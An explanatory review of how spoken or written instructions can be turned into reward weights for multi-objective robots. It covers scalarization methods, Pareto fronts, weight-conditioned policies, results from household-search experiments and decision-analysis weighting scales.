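# Turning Spoken or Written Instructions into Reward Weights for Robots

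## Robots with several objectives and the weights that balance them

A robot that works around people usually has several competing aims, such as speed, a comfortable distance from bystanders and care with the furniture. Engineers balance these aims with numbers called weights, but the person who gives the robot its task has only words to say what they want. Translating those words into weights has become a research problem in its own right, spanning robotics, language processing and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward).

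In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) use a household robot to show how the same task can require different weights. At midnight, a user asks the robot to find an object without disturbing a child who has just fallen asleep, so it must search the house thoroughly and avoid bumping into anything. On another day, a user in a hurry wants the same object quickly, and a knock against a chair leg matters little. Hwang and colleagues suggest weights of 0 for time efficiency, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety in the first case, and 1, 0 and 0 in the second. Weights can balance only the objectives a designer has already defined, and none of these measures noise. The safety objective penalises collisions, so a robot with a loud motor could wake the child without losing any reward.

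### Rewards, weights and the Pareto front

An objective is one thing that earns the agent reward. At each step the agent receives a reward vector r, a list with one reward per objective. The weight vector w has the same length, and each number in it sets how much the matching reward counts. Linear scalarization turns the reward vector into one number, the weighted sum w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ. A step that gains 1 for time and 0.5 for exploration but loses 1 for safety is worth 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55 under the midnight weights and 1 under the urgent weights.

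The total reward from a way of behaving matters more than the reward from a single step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines its value as the expected return V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. The subscripts count time steps, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Like r, V is a vector with one entry per objective. Because the weighted sum is linear, w·V equals the expected return of the single reward w·r, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that non-linear combinations lack this property. "As fast as you like, provided you never wake the child" requires a non-linear combination because it sets a threshold, while a weighted sum only trades one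 objective against another at a fixed rate.

The table gives invented returns for four ways of searching the house, with their scores under the two weight vectors.

| Behaviour | Time efficiency | Exploration | Safety | Midnight score | Urgent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash through the rooms | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Slow, careful sweep | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Slow, clumsy sweep | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
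| Middling search | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The clumsy sweep is no faster than the careful one and worse on the other two objectives, so no sensible user would want it. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so any policy that improves on one of them in one objective does worse in another. The dash, the careful sweep and the middling search are all on the Pareto front.

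Yet no weight vector selects the middling search. The average of the dash and the careful sweep is (0.55, 0.45, 0.6), which beats the middling search on every objective, so at least one of the two scores higher than the middling search whatever the weights. Hayes and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that some weight vector selects, and this set can be smaller than the Pareto front. A user who only needs a good balance on average over many errands loses nothing, since the robot can alternate between dashing and sweeping. But if the user wants every errand done at a moderate pace, changing the weights cannot produce that from these four behaviours.

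Much of the literature takes w from the simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses it for trucks, and Hwang and colleagues use it for their household robot. Weights on the simplex represent relative importance, so the weight on safety can rise from 0.7 to 0.8 only if the other weights fall by a total of 0.1. A user who cares strongly about every objective also gets the same equal weights as one who cares little about any of them.

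*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses independent weights, each between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance to obstacles, distance to humans and velocity, so all four can be high at once. If the reward contained only those four terms, it would make no difference whether every weight was 1 or 0.2, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of behaviours. But the robot also has to reach its goal without collisions, and because those demands are fixed, raising or lowering all four weights together can still change its behaviour.

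The effect of either kind of weight depends on the units of the rewards, because a weight sets how much one unit of an objective contributes. A weight of 0.7 for safety means little unless the maximum safety penalty is known. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) addresses this by giving all its adjustable rewards the same range, from −10 to 0 per step.

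### The goal and the trade-off

The first part of "Find my keys, and be quiet about it" names the robot's goal. The second part concerns how much of one objective the robot should give up for another while pursuing that goal, and reward weights express this trade-off. Hwang and colleagues leave success out of the user's preferences, reasoning that people expect it by default.

The reward vector of de Heuvel and colleagues' navigation robot has the same division. One entry combines progress towards the goal with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, and its weight stays at one whatever the user prefers. The other entries reward distance from the human, efficiency and resemblance to a demonstrated path, and the user can change their weights. These entries can still outweigh the first, because all of them are added together. An episode can last 300 steps, so a penalty of 10 per step from the adjustable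 entries would total 3,000, three times the collision penalty.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, draw a similar distinction between "What-level" and "How-level" instructions. Their "How-level" category covers more than trade-offs. It also includes instructions such as "grasp the carrot by its green end", which asks for a particular action without balancing objectives. They tested five vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a sentence directly to robot movements. In simulation, they reran failed attempts, either changing only the random seed or adding a corrective sentence to the instruction. Across the three general-purpose models, 28.2% of the failed attempts succeeded when only the seed changed, and 12.8% succeeded with the correction. When the correction gave the opposite advice, 11.8% succeeded, so the content of the advice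 made little difference to success.

That result gives some support to putting an explicit weight vector between the sentence and the controller. People can read the numbers, and engineers can train or build the controller to respond to them. The support is indirect because Park and colleagues tested advice about grasps, paths and timing, not requests to change the balance between objectives.

Some instructions about how to do a task need only one number. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to place requests such as "wipe firmly" on a single scale from gentle to forceful. They describe "wipe firmly but slowly" as beyond their method because it involves two scales that may conflict. Weights are meant for instructions like this one.

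### Where the weights enter

A designer can fix the weights before training a new policy. In the usual routine, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, watches what it does and revises the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that this process is half-blind and leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that the people affected should decide. A language model can take over part of the work. In *MAPL* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues described each objective in plain words and had a large language model compare the movements of four-legged robots on each one separately. They trained a scoring model on these judgements, then combined its separate scores into one reward to train the policy. They report that this method performed as well as or better than expert-designed rewards in four environments. However, a user who later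 wants a different balance has to wait for another round of training.

Weights can also steer a policy after it has been trained. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) trains agents on the reward vector and can produce a weight-conditioned policy, a single controller that takes the weight vector w as an input. Hwang and colleagues drew a random weight vector from the simplex for every training episode and fed it to the network along with the camera image. The network learned behaviours for the whole range of weights, so a new vector changes what the robot does without retraining. Training a separate policy for each weight vector becomes impractical as objectives are added, because the number of weight combinations grows exponentially.

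Model predictive control (MPC) needs no learned policy. The planner computes the lowest-cost motion over a short time ahead, carries out the first part and plans again. The cost is a weighted sum of terms that acts as a reward with the sign reversed, and new weights take effect when the robot next replans. Designers can make collision avoidance a constraint that every plan must satisfy instead of a term in the sum, as Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) did in *Hey Robot!*, where a language model sets the weights.

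The choice among these routes determines whether an instruction can change a robot's behavior while it is running. A weight-conditioned policy or a planner can respond to "Slow down, there are children here", but the instruction comes too late for a robot whose weights were set before training.

### Why use language at all

Users could set the weights themselves, but Sethuraman and colleagues argue that people find preference vectors hard to specify and interpret, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say that adapting a cost function requires in-depth knowledge of the system. A slider with a visible meaning is easier to use. In *PECAN* (2024), by Nemlekar, Sanchez and Losey, users chose a robot arm's style by picking a value on a learned scale, and the interface displayed how far from the user the arm had moved. Robledo and colleagues say such interfaces give users precise control. Language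 lacks this precision because a phrase like "a bit more pressure than before" doesn't specify an exact force.

A demonstration provides much more information than a slider setting but takes more effort and skill. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), participants had trouble steering the robot by remote control. Choosing the better of two trajectories takes less skill, but each answer provides little information. It doesn't show how much the user prefers one trajectory to the other, so Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people record that on a slider. Comparisons also take time. Participants in the 2020 study complained of waiting about 45 seconds for the system to generate each question.

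*PrefPI* (2026) reports that 150 preference-labelled trajectories, in five rounds of 30, made a robot finish a task nearly twice as fast. An instruction such as "go faster" takes much less feedback, but the new weight vector it produces can only draw on what a trained policy has already learned to do, whereas *PrefPI* pushed the policy into behaviour outside its original range.

A person can instruct a robot in a sentence without demonstrating the task or knowing how the controller works. The sentence can cover several objectives and give a reason ("the baby is asleep") from which a listener could work out the rest. But the speaker doesn't give numerical weights, so something has to supply them. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the most accurate weights came from comparisons between groups of trajectories, not from language.

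A language-to-weights translator, whatever form it takes, turns the user's words into weights. The controller turns those weights into behaviour, and the user watches the robot and decides whether it did what they meant. The change in behaviour is not proportional to the error in the weights. In the table above, if exploration has zero weight and the time and safety weights sum to 1, any time weight from 0.47 to 1 selects the dash. If the user's true time weight is 0.9, a translator that outputs 0.6 still produces the dash. But if the true weight is 0.48, an output of 0.45 sends the robot on the slow sweep when the user wanted the dash, even though the error is much smaller. An experiment that compares a translator's weights with an expert's can therefore give a different answer from one that asks users whether the robot did what they wanted.

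## What changing a weight does to behaviour

Weights set how much of one reward a robot should give up to gain more of another. If speed has a weight of 0.75 and quiet a weight of 0.25, the robot should give up a unit of speed only if it gains more than three units of quiet. How fast and how quietly the robot moves also depends on how the designer measured each reward and on what the building allows.

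### Three routes to the kitchen

Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by three routes, each with a reward for speed and a reward for quiet. Route A crosses a tiled hall and earns (1, 0). Route B is mostly carpeted and earns (0.7, 0.7). Route C goes the long way round over carpet and earns (0, 1). Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on quiet. The weighted sums are w for A, 0.7 for B and 1 − w for C, so the robot takes A when w is above 0.7, C when w is below 0.3, and B in between.

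The robot still takes route B when w rises from 0.35 to 0.65, although w has nearly doubled. Raising w from 0.69 to 0.71 makes it switch to route A, through the tiled hall. The switch comes at 0.7 because route B scores 0.3 units lower than route A on speed and 0.7 units higher on quiet. At that weight, a unit of speed counts as much as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, units of quiet, so the two routes score equally.

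A sudden switch does not always lose the user much value. Regret is the value lost, measured by the user's true weights, when the robot acts on estimated ones. If the true weight on speed is 0.72 and the translator outputs 0.68, the robot takes B instead of A and the regret is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02. If the true weight is 0.95, the same output gives a regret of 0.25. Regret is small near a switch because the two routes have almost the same score there, although the user will still notice the different route.

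*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger task with the same pattern. In its simulated Minecart problem, a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights act as the prices of the ores and fuel. The possible weight vectors divide into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, fuel is so expensive that the best policy is to collect nothing. In the other six, the cart favours the first ore, the second, or whichever it can collect quickly, and it accelerates less when fuel costs more. A price change that stays within one region should not change the cart's behaviour.

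### Units change what a number means

Changing the unit for quiet might multiply that reward by 10. Route A still earns (1, 0), but B now earns (0.7, 7) and C earns (0, 10). B wins only when w is between about 0.81 and 0.96. With equal weights, the robot now chooses C instead of B, although the routes and the user have not changed.

If the quiet reward grows by a factor c, the designer can restore the original choice exactly by replacing the weight w with cw/(cw + 1 − w). For example, when c is 10, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.91. A language-to-weights translator that receives only the names of the objectives lacks the information to make this correction.

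Giving every reward the same range, as de Heuvel and colleagues did, removes the arbitrary units, but equal weights can still have unequal influence because the choice depends on how much the available behaviours differ on each reward. Suppose the owner carpets the whole house, so that the quiet rewards for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.97 and 1. The scale still runs from 0 to 1, but the routes now differ by at most 0.1, and equal weights select A.

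| Situation | Robot takes C | Robot takes B | Robot takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | w below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| Quiet reward multiplied by 10 | w below 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.96 | above 0.96 |
| Carpet on every route | w below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.19 | above 0.19 |

The household robot of Hwang and colleagues has five objectives with very different units.

| Objective | Reward |
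|---|---|
| Time efficiency | −0.01 at every step |
| Path efficiency | Depends on the distance to the target before and after the step |
| House exploration | 0.1 for each location the robot visits for the first time, until it sees the target |
| Object exploration | 4 times the share of the house's objects that newly come into view |
| Safety | −0.005 for each nearby point the robot cannot reach, when there are enough of them to pass a threshold |

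With equal weights, and ignoring discounting, visiting a new location is worth ten steps of time. Making the weight on house exploration four times the others raises this to 40 steps, while making the weight on time four times the others lowers it to 2.5. These figures are easier to interpret than the weights, but a designer needs the reward definitions to calculate them.

The effect of the safety weight also depends on how safety is defined. Hwang and colleagues describe the safety objective as avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck. Their formula counts unreachable points on a 13 by 13 grid around the robot, spaced 25 centimetres apart, so it penalises closeness to walls and furniture whether or not the robot touches them. If 40 such points pass the threshold, the penalty for that step is 0.2, twenty times the time penalty. The published formula applies the safety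 penalty only while the target is in view. The published formula for path efficiency gives a larger reward the farther the robot is from the target, which looks like a misprint.

### Behaviour that no weights select

Now suppose route B earns only (0.4, 0.4). Like the middling search in the earlier table, it is on the Pareto front, but no weights select it because its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of A and C scores at least 0.5.

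Where the Pareto front bends inwards, the weighted sum always prefers a point on one side of the dent to any point inside it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same situation. If policies may choose actions at random, the front has no such dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

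Random choice helps only on average, as with the robot that alternates between dashing and sweeping, and it gives the user little control. At w = 0.5, always taking A, always taking C and every random mixture of the two score the same. At any other weight, the robot should always take A or always take C. The user therefore cannot use the weight to specify, say, a mixture with 70% of trips through the hall. Qiu and colleagues cite this as a weakness of linear scalarization even when policies may be random.

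Chebyshev scalarization, which many papers spell "Tchebycheff", can select points inside a dent. For each objective, it multiplies the weight by the gap between the best value any policy achieves and the value of the policy being scored. The score is the largest weighted gap, maxᵢ wᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ), and lower is better. Qiu and colleagues add a small constant to each best value.

Without that constant, A scores 1 − w and C scores w. The weakened B falls 0.6 short on both objectives, so it scores 0.6 times the larger of w and 1 − w. B now wins when w is between 0.375 and 0.625. With the original B, at (0.7, 0.7), the range is about 0.23 to 0.77, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for the weighted sum. A weight of 0.75 on speed therefore selects A under the weighted sum but B under this formula, so a weight vector has a definite meaning only once the designer has chosen the formula.

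Qiu and colleagues proved that Chebyshev scalarization with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not. It can also return a policy that equals another on one objective but is worse on the other. Learning Pareto-optimal policies this way by trial and error is still hard, partly because Chebyshev scalarization, like other non-linear ways of combining objectives, doesn't reduce to a single reward at each step.

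Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on a simulated submarine that can collect treasure nearby or travel farther for more valuable treasure. The objectives are treasure and time. The Pareto front has ten solutions and bends inwards. They trained agents with 11 evenly spaced weight settings and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found two solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Chebyshev scalarization found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without using weights, found nine.

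In a second task, where a robot moves through four rooms collecting three types of object, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarization. Shah and Jeewa's results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, though their discussion gives 14 and 11. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle this task because it stores separate values for every combination of situation and action. These were small grid worlds, and the agents used tables of values instead of neural networks, so the exact counts are weak evidence about a robot with a camera.

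Later work tries to make the Chebyshev formula easier to learn from. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) attribute the difficulty in deep reinforcement learning to unstable training. Their method moves towards the exact formula when the objectives agree and back towards a smoother approximation when they conflict. They report that it finds policies on inward-bending parts of the front that weighted sums cannot reach. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, a smoothed Chebyshev formula was the most robust of several formulas on strongly inward-bending fronts. The formula needs the best achievable value on each objective, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance, so the benchmark uses a running estimate.

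Another option is a threshold. If the robot must earn at least 0.4 for quiet and otherwise go as fast as possible, it takes the weakened route B. Lexicographic order ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. With quiet ranked first, the robot takes C, and it would still take C if a much faster route earned 0.99 for quiet. Taken literally, "Quiet matters more than anything" describes this rule, though most people who say it would probably accept the faster route.

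A translator that outputs only a weight vector cannot express a threshold or a strict ranking of objectives. Its designer assumes, before the user gives any instruction, that every preference is a fixed trade-off between objectives. Hwang and colleagues state this assumption and leave non-linear preferences to future work.

### Training one policy for many weights

Even within those limits, a robot needs a policy that responds when the weights change. Abels and colleagues built a network that takes the weight vector and an image of the scene as input. For each possible action, it predicts a separate expected return for each objective. The agent then takes the action whose predictions have the highest weighted sum.

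If such a network trains only on the current weights, it can forget how to behave under earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore trained it on each stored experience twice, once with the current weight vector and once with a random earlier one. In Minecart, they measured regret, which is how far each episode's weighted return fell below the best possible for the current weights. The agent knew those weights, so any regret came from imperfect learning rather than a wrong estimate of what the user wanted. When the weights changed rarely but sharply, average regret was 0.253 with this method and 0.347 with training only on the current weights. Keeping a more varied store of past experience reduced it to 0.180. When the weights shifted gradually and often, regret was 0.222, compared with 0.398 for a network that didn't receive the weights.

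A good behaviour that the agent discovers under one weight vector may be even better under another. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, changed the training rule to exploit this. To update the network's predictions for one weight vector, the rule also compares the returns predicted for other vectors and uses those with the highest weighted sum. They report about twice the average performance of the earlier approach in the video game Super Mario Bros with random preferences. Their method covers all linear preferences but only those, so it misses the inward-bending parts of the front.

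Hwang and colleagues applied the idea to a robot that searches simulated houses for an object using only a colour camera. For each training episode, they drew the five weights uniformly from the simplex and kept them fixed. A frozen, pre-trained vision network processed the camera image. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, then chose whether to move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, or declare the search finished. They trained the robot with a multi-objective version of DD-PPO, which runs many simulations in parallel and gradually makes actions with better-than-expected returns more likely. Training in ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated houses, took 130 million steps across 10,000 houses.

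A small network expands the five weights to 30 numbers, and a codebook of 30 learned vectors turns these into the representation that the policy uses. Hwang and colleagues say this helps the policy with weight combinations that were not in its training. They compared three ways of supplying the weights after 50 million training steps, using 11 weight settings. Average success was 39.6% with the codebook and 39.3% with the raw weights, but the codebook more than halved the variation between settings. A lookup table, which accepts only whole-number weights from 0 to 10, had slightly higher average success at 40.9% and the least variation. However, the codebook produced more direct paths than the table and accepts any weights on the simplex.

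### How the household robot responded

In the version of their paper presented at CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference, Hwang and colleagues report results for 100 searches in houses the robot had not seen before. They compared equal weights with settings that gave one objective a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. A search succeeded if the robot declared it finished while the target was in view and within a metre. The exploration and safety scores below are normalised, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns.

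| Objective with the highest weight | Success | Average steps | House exploration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.600 | 86.07 | 0.336 | 0.770 |
| Time efficiency | 0.560 | 51.76 | 0.078 | 0.772 |
| Path efficiency | 0.650 | 115.35 | 0.451 | 0.665 |
| House exploration | 0.680 | 159.44 | 0.995 | 0.563 |
| Object exploration | 0.650 | 94.89 | 0.358 | 0.754 |
| Safety | 0.500 | 51.89 | 0.083 | 0.829 |

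Changing the weights changed behaviour without retraining. Each objective scored best, or tied for best, when it had the highest weight. When house exploration had the highest weight, it almost tripled compared with equal weights, and searches took nearly twice as long. The effects on success are less certain. A success rate from 100 searches has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the rise from 0.600 to 0.680 could be chance. The gap between 0.680 with house exploration and 0.500 with safety is harder to attribute to chance.

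The robot's searches took almost the same number of steps whether it prioritised time (51.76) or safety (51.89). When it prioritised safety, it saw fewer objects and had a somewhat higher safety score.

The reward definitions suggest why. The time and safety penalties both build up as the search goes on, and the robot can stop them by declaring that it has finished. With safety as the top priority, the 100 searches took 5,189 steps in total. Since each search could last up to 500 steps, at most ten can have run out of time, so at least 40 of the 50 failures must have ended with the robot wrongly declaring success. Someone who asks for care because a child is asleep probably doesn't want the robot to stop searching sooner.

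In some individual searches, the safety weight made the robot move more safely. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, the robot took a wider detour instead of a direct but narrow route. In another, it passed smoothly through a door where it had been stuck for 20 steps when house exploration was the top priority. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such differences occurred.

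Prioritising time and prioritising safety also led to similar behaviour in RoboTHOR, a second set of simulated homes, where Hwang and colleagues gave the chosen objective ten times the weight of the others. Searches averaged 156.47 steps with time prioritised and 156.77 with safety prioritised, and the total safety penalties were 1.500 and 1.485 respectively. With equal weights, the penalty was 3.162. Prioritising house exploration also reduced it, to 1.885, even though that lowered the relative weight on safety. This could reflect imperfect training or chance, but either way the safety weight was a poor predictor of how safely the robot behaved.

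Raising the same weight can have opposite effects in different environments. Hwang and colleagues also trained robots to move as far as possible from their starting point, with time, house exploration and safety as the objectives. Prioritising house exploration lowered the safety score from 0.522 to 0.089 in ProcTHOR but raised it from 0.688 to 0.932 in RoboTHOR, almost as high as when safety was prioritised. The priorities were stronger in RoboTHOR, ten to one instead of three to one, and the scores are normalised separately, but those differences don't explain why the score fell in one environment and rose in the other.

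Hwang and colleagues argue that their single policy follows priorities better than separate policies trained for each one, but the evidence is mixed. When path efficiency was the top priority, their policy scored 0.907 on that objective and the separate policy scored 0.515. For time, object exploration and safety, the two approaches scored nearly the same. The separate policy for house exploration explored far more, scoring 2.868 against 0.995, but found the target in only 20% of searches. Some of the comparison figures also appear to come from fewer searches than the stated 100. A success rate of 0.611 appears three times, and it isn't possible with 100 searches but matches 11 out of 18. The average lengths in those rows also fit 18 searches. The stronger argument for a single policy is that it needs one training run instead of five.

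Hwang and colleagues raised the safety weight from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.714, then 0.9, and split the rest among the other four objectives. The safety reward increased and the house exploration reward fell. If the other four weights are equal, safety counts 1, 4, 10 and 36 times as much as each of them, respectively. The step from 0.714 to 0.9 is smaller than the step from 0.2 to 0.5, but it multiplies this ratio by almost as much (3.6 compared with 4).

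Four settings are too few to show whether the robot's behaviour changes gradually or in jumps, and averaging across houses makes this harder to see. In the kitchen example the robot switches routes at 0.3 and 0.7, but in a house with a different layout it would switch at different values. Across many houses, each small increase in the weight makes a few robots change route, so the average reward changes smoothly. A user in one house could raise the safety weight several times without any effect, and then the next small increase could make the robot take a completely different route.

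## What ordinary words say about a trade-off

Few users will ask a robot to set its weight on quiet to 0.6. They are more likely to say that quiet matters most, that it matters much more than speed, or that a child is asleep. The table sorts such instructions by what a translator can infer from them about the weight vector w.

| Instruction | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
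| "Quiet matters most" | A ranking: no weight is larger than the weight on quiet | How much larger that weight is, and how the other objectives compare |
| "Quiet is much more important than speed" | A ratio between two weights | The size of the ratio, and every other weight |
| "A bit slower" | A direction away from the current behaviour | How far to go, and which objective should gain |
| "Never come within a metre of me" | A limit on behaviour | All the weights |
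| "My child is asleep" | A circumstance | Which objectives it affects, and by how much |
| No mention of an objective | Possibly nothing | Whether the user is indifferent or assumes a default |

A direction such as "a bit slower" is relative to what the robot is doing now, so the translator needs the current weights. In the kitchen example, route A is fast and loud, C is slow and quiet, and B lies between them. If the robot is on B, a small cut in the weight on speed may not change its route, while a larger one can send it to C, which may be more than a bit slower. A translator that can predict the robot's behaviour could look for the next slower option and set weights that make the robot choose it.

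An instruction can describe a circumstance without comparing objectives. From "my child is asleep", a person would infer that noise matters, that it matters most near the bedroom, and that it will matter less once the child wakes up. A fixed weight vector can express only the first of these. The instruction also suggests a noise threshold, because once the robot is too quiet to wake the child, making it even quieter has no benefit.

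### Limits and absolute priorities

No weight can express "never come within a metre of me". Suppose a robot loses one unit of reward for each second it spends within a metre of the user and one unit for each second the trip takes. With weights of 0.9 on distance and 0.1 on time, it will pass too close for two seconds if that saves more than 18 seconds. Raising the weight on distance to 0.99 moves the break-even point to 198 seconds. At a weight of 1, the robot never comes that close to save time, but the weight on time is then 0, so it has no reason to hurry even when nobody is near.

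A constraint, like the one that rules out collisions in Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' planner, enforces what the user asked for. The designer still has to decide what the robot should do when no path satisfies the constraint, for instance when the user walks up to the robot in a narrow corridor.

"At all costs" sounds like a lexicographic order. Taken literally, "keep away from the baby at all costs" would send the robot to the farthest corner of the house and keep it there. The speaker probably means a distance beyond which more separation makes no difference. That distance is also a limit, but the speaker hasn't given a number for it.

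Some phrases do supply the number. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, a linguistics paper, contrasts plain "long" with "two meters long", "longer than this knife" and "too long to fit in the rack", which fix a threshold by a measurement, another object or a purpose. Instructions to robots can fix a threshold in the same ways, as in "within a metre", "slower than now" and "too loud for a sleeping child", but "be quiet" does not.

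### How much a ranking leaves open

With three objectives, such as quiet, speed and distance from people, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective. "Quiet matters most" narrows the possible weights to a third of the triangle, where the weight on quiet can still be anything from 1/3 to 1. The centre of that region is about (0.61, 0.19, 0.19), in the order quiet, speed, distance.

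If the user adds that speed comes second and distance third, a sixth of the triangle remains. It is a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Averaging the corners gives its centre, about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The extra information moves weight from distance to speed but leaves the weight on quiet unchanged.

Decision analysts call this centre the rank-order centroid. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, give the general formula, in which the objective ranked i out of n gets the weight

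wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

The centre is a sensible choice if every weight vector in the region is equally likely to be the user's. Because the weighted sum is linear, a behaviour's average score over the region equals its score at the centre, so the behaviour that scores best there has the lowest average regret. Suppose a user says only that speed matters more than quiet on the way to the kitchen. The weight on speed then lies between 0.5 and 1, so the centre is 0.75 and the robot takes A. B is better for 40% of the possible weights, but its average regret is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for A.

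Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, evaluated three formulas for turning ranks into weights and found the centroid the most accurate at picking the best option. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* later tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had actually given, and a different formula came closest on average. Another formula, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one ranked above it, did just as well on three of the measures. For three objectives it gives about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23), which is much more even than the centroid's weights. For two it gives 0.58 and 0.42, so the robot would take B.

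Adding objectives makes a full ranking look more informative than it is. Hwang and colleagues' household robot has five objectives. Ranking all five narrows the possible weights to 1/120 of the simplex, but the largest weight can still be anything from 0.2 to 1.

### From "more important" to a number

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed between 1971 and 1975, is an established method in decision analysis for turning phrases such as "moderately more important" into ratios. A person compares objectives two at a time, and each verbal answer stands for a number. On the scale in R. W. Saaty's *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1987), "moderate" importance of one objective over another means 3 to 1. With two objectives, that gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

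Whole-number ratios space the weights unevenly. Going from "equal" to "moderate" raises the larger weight by 0.25, while going from "very strong" to "extreme" raises it by only 0.025. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, proposed balanced scales that keep the words but change the numbers. *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies* (Hayashi, 1999) gives a version in which step t on Saaty's scale becomes the ratio (9 + t)/(11 − t). With two objectives, each of the eight steps from 1 to 9 then adds 0.05 to the larger weight.

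The table applies both scales to a user who says how much more important speed is than quiet on the way to the kitchen.

| Speed compared with quiet | Saaty's ratio | Weight on speed | Route | Balanced ratio | Weight on speed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.50 | B | 1.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.75 | A | 1.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Strong | 5 | 0.83 | A | 2.33 | 0.70 | A or B (tie) |
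| Very strong | 7 | 0.88 | A | 4.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Extreme | 9 | 0.90 | A | 9.00 | 0.90 | A |

The same user instruction, "moderately more important", leads the robot through the tiled hall on one scale and over the carpet on the other.

An example in R. W. Saaty's article shows how loosely everyday phrases match the numbers. The article applies the AHP to a teenage son's choice of university and describes ambience as "a little more important" than either academics or location. But in the comparison table, ambience is 3 times as important as academics and 7 times as important as location, and the resulting weights are 0.49 for ambience and 0.05 for location. A translator with only the prose would be unlikely to infer such a large gap.

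Thomas L. Saaty (1999) defends the scale's whole numbers in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. He says a person comparing two items should take the less important one as the unit and judge how many times more important the other is. He derives the scale from research on perception, in which equal steps in sensation correspond to equal percentage increases in the stimulus. He rejects 1.3 as a substitute for 2 because nobody would use it to compare two people with one person. This is a good reason to write "twice as many" as 2, but it doesn't show that a person who says "moderately more important" has a ratio of 3 in mind.

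In *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997) asked people to adjust the heights of bars to show what such phrases meant, and to compare the areas of different shapes in words. The meaning of a phrase varied from person to person and with the set of things they were comparing. Some other scales gave more accurate estimates than Saaty's. In an earlier summary of the paper, Salo and Hämäläinen (1996) call it problematic to assume that words stand for the same numbers for every speaker and in every context.

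Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger experiment over the internet with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs they might take, chose two to five criteria and weighted them by five methods. One method was the AHP, which turned participants' words into either Saaty's numbers or the balanced ones. On average, the most important criterion was weighted 3.8 to 3.9 times as heavily as the second with Saaty's numbers and 2.2 to 2.4 times with the balanced ones. For three of the other methods, in which the same people gave points or made explicit trade-offs, the average ratios were only 1.2 to 1.6.

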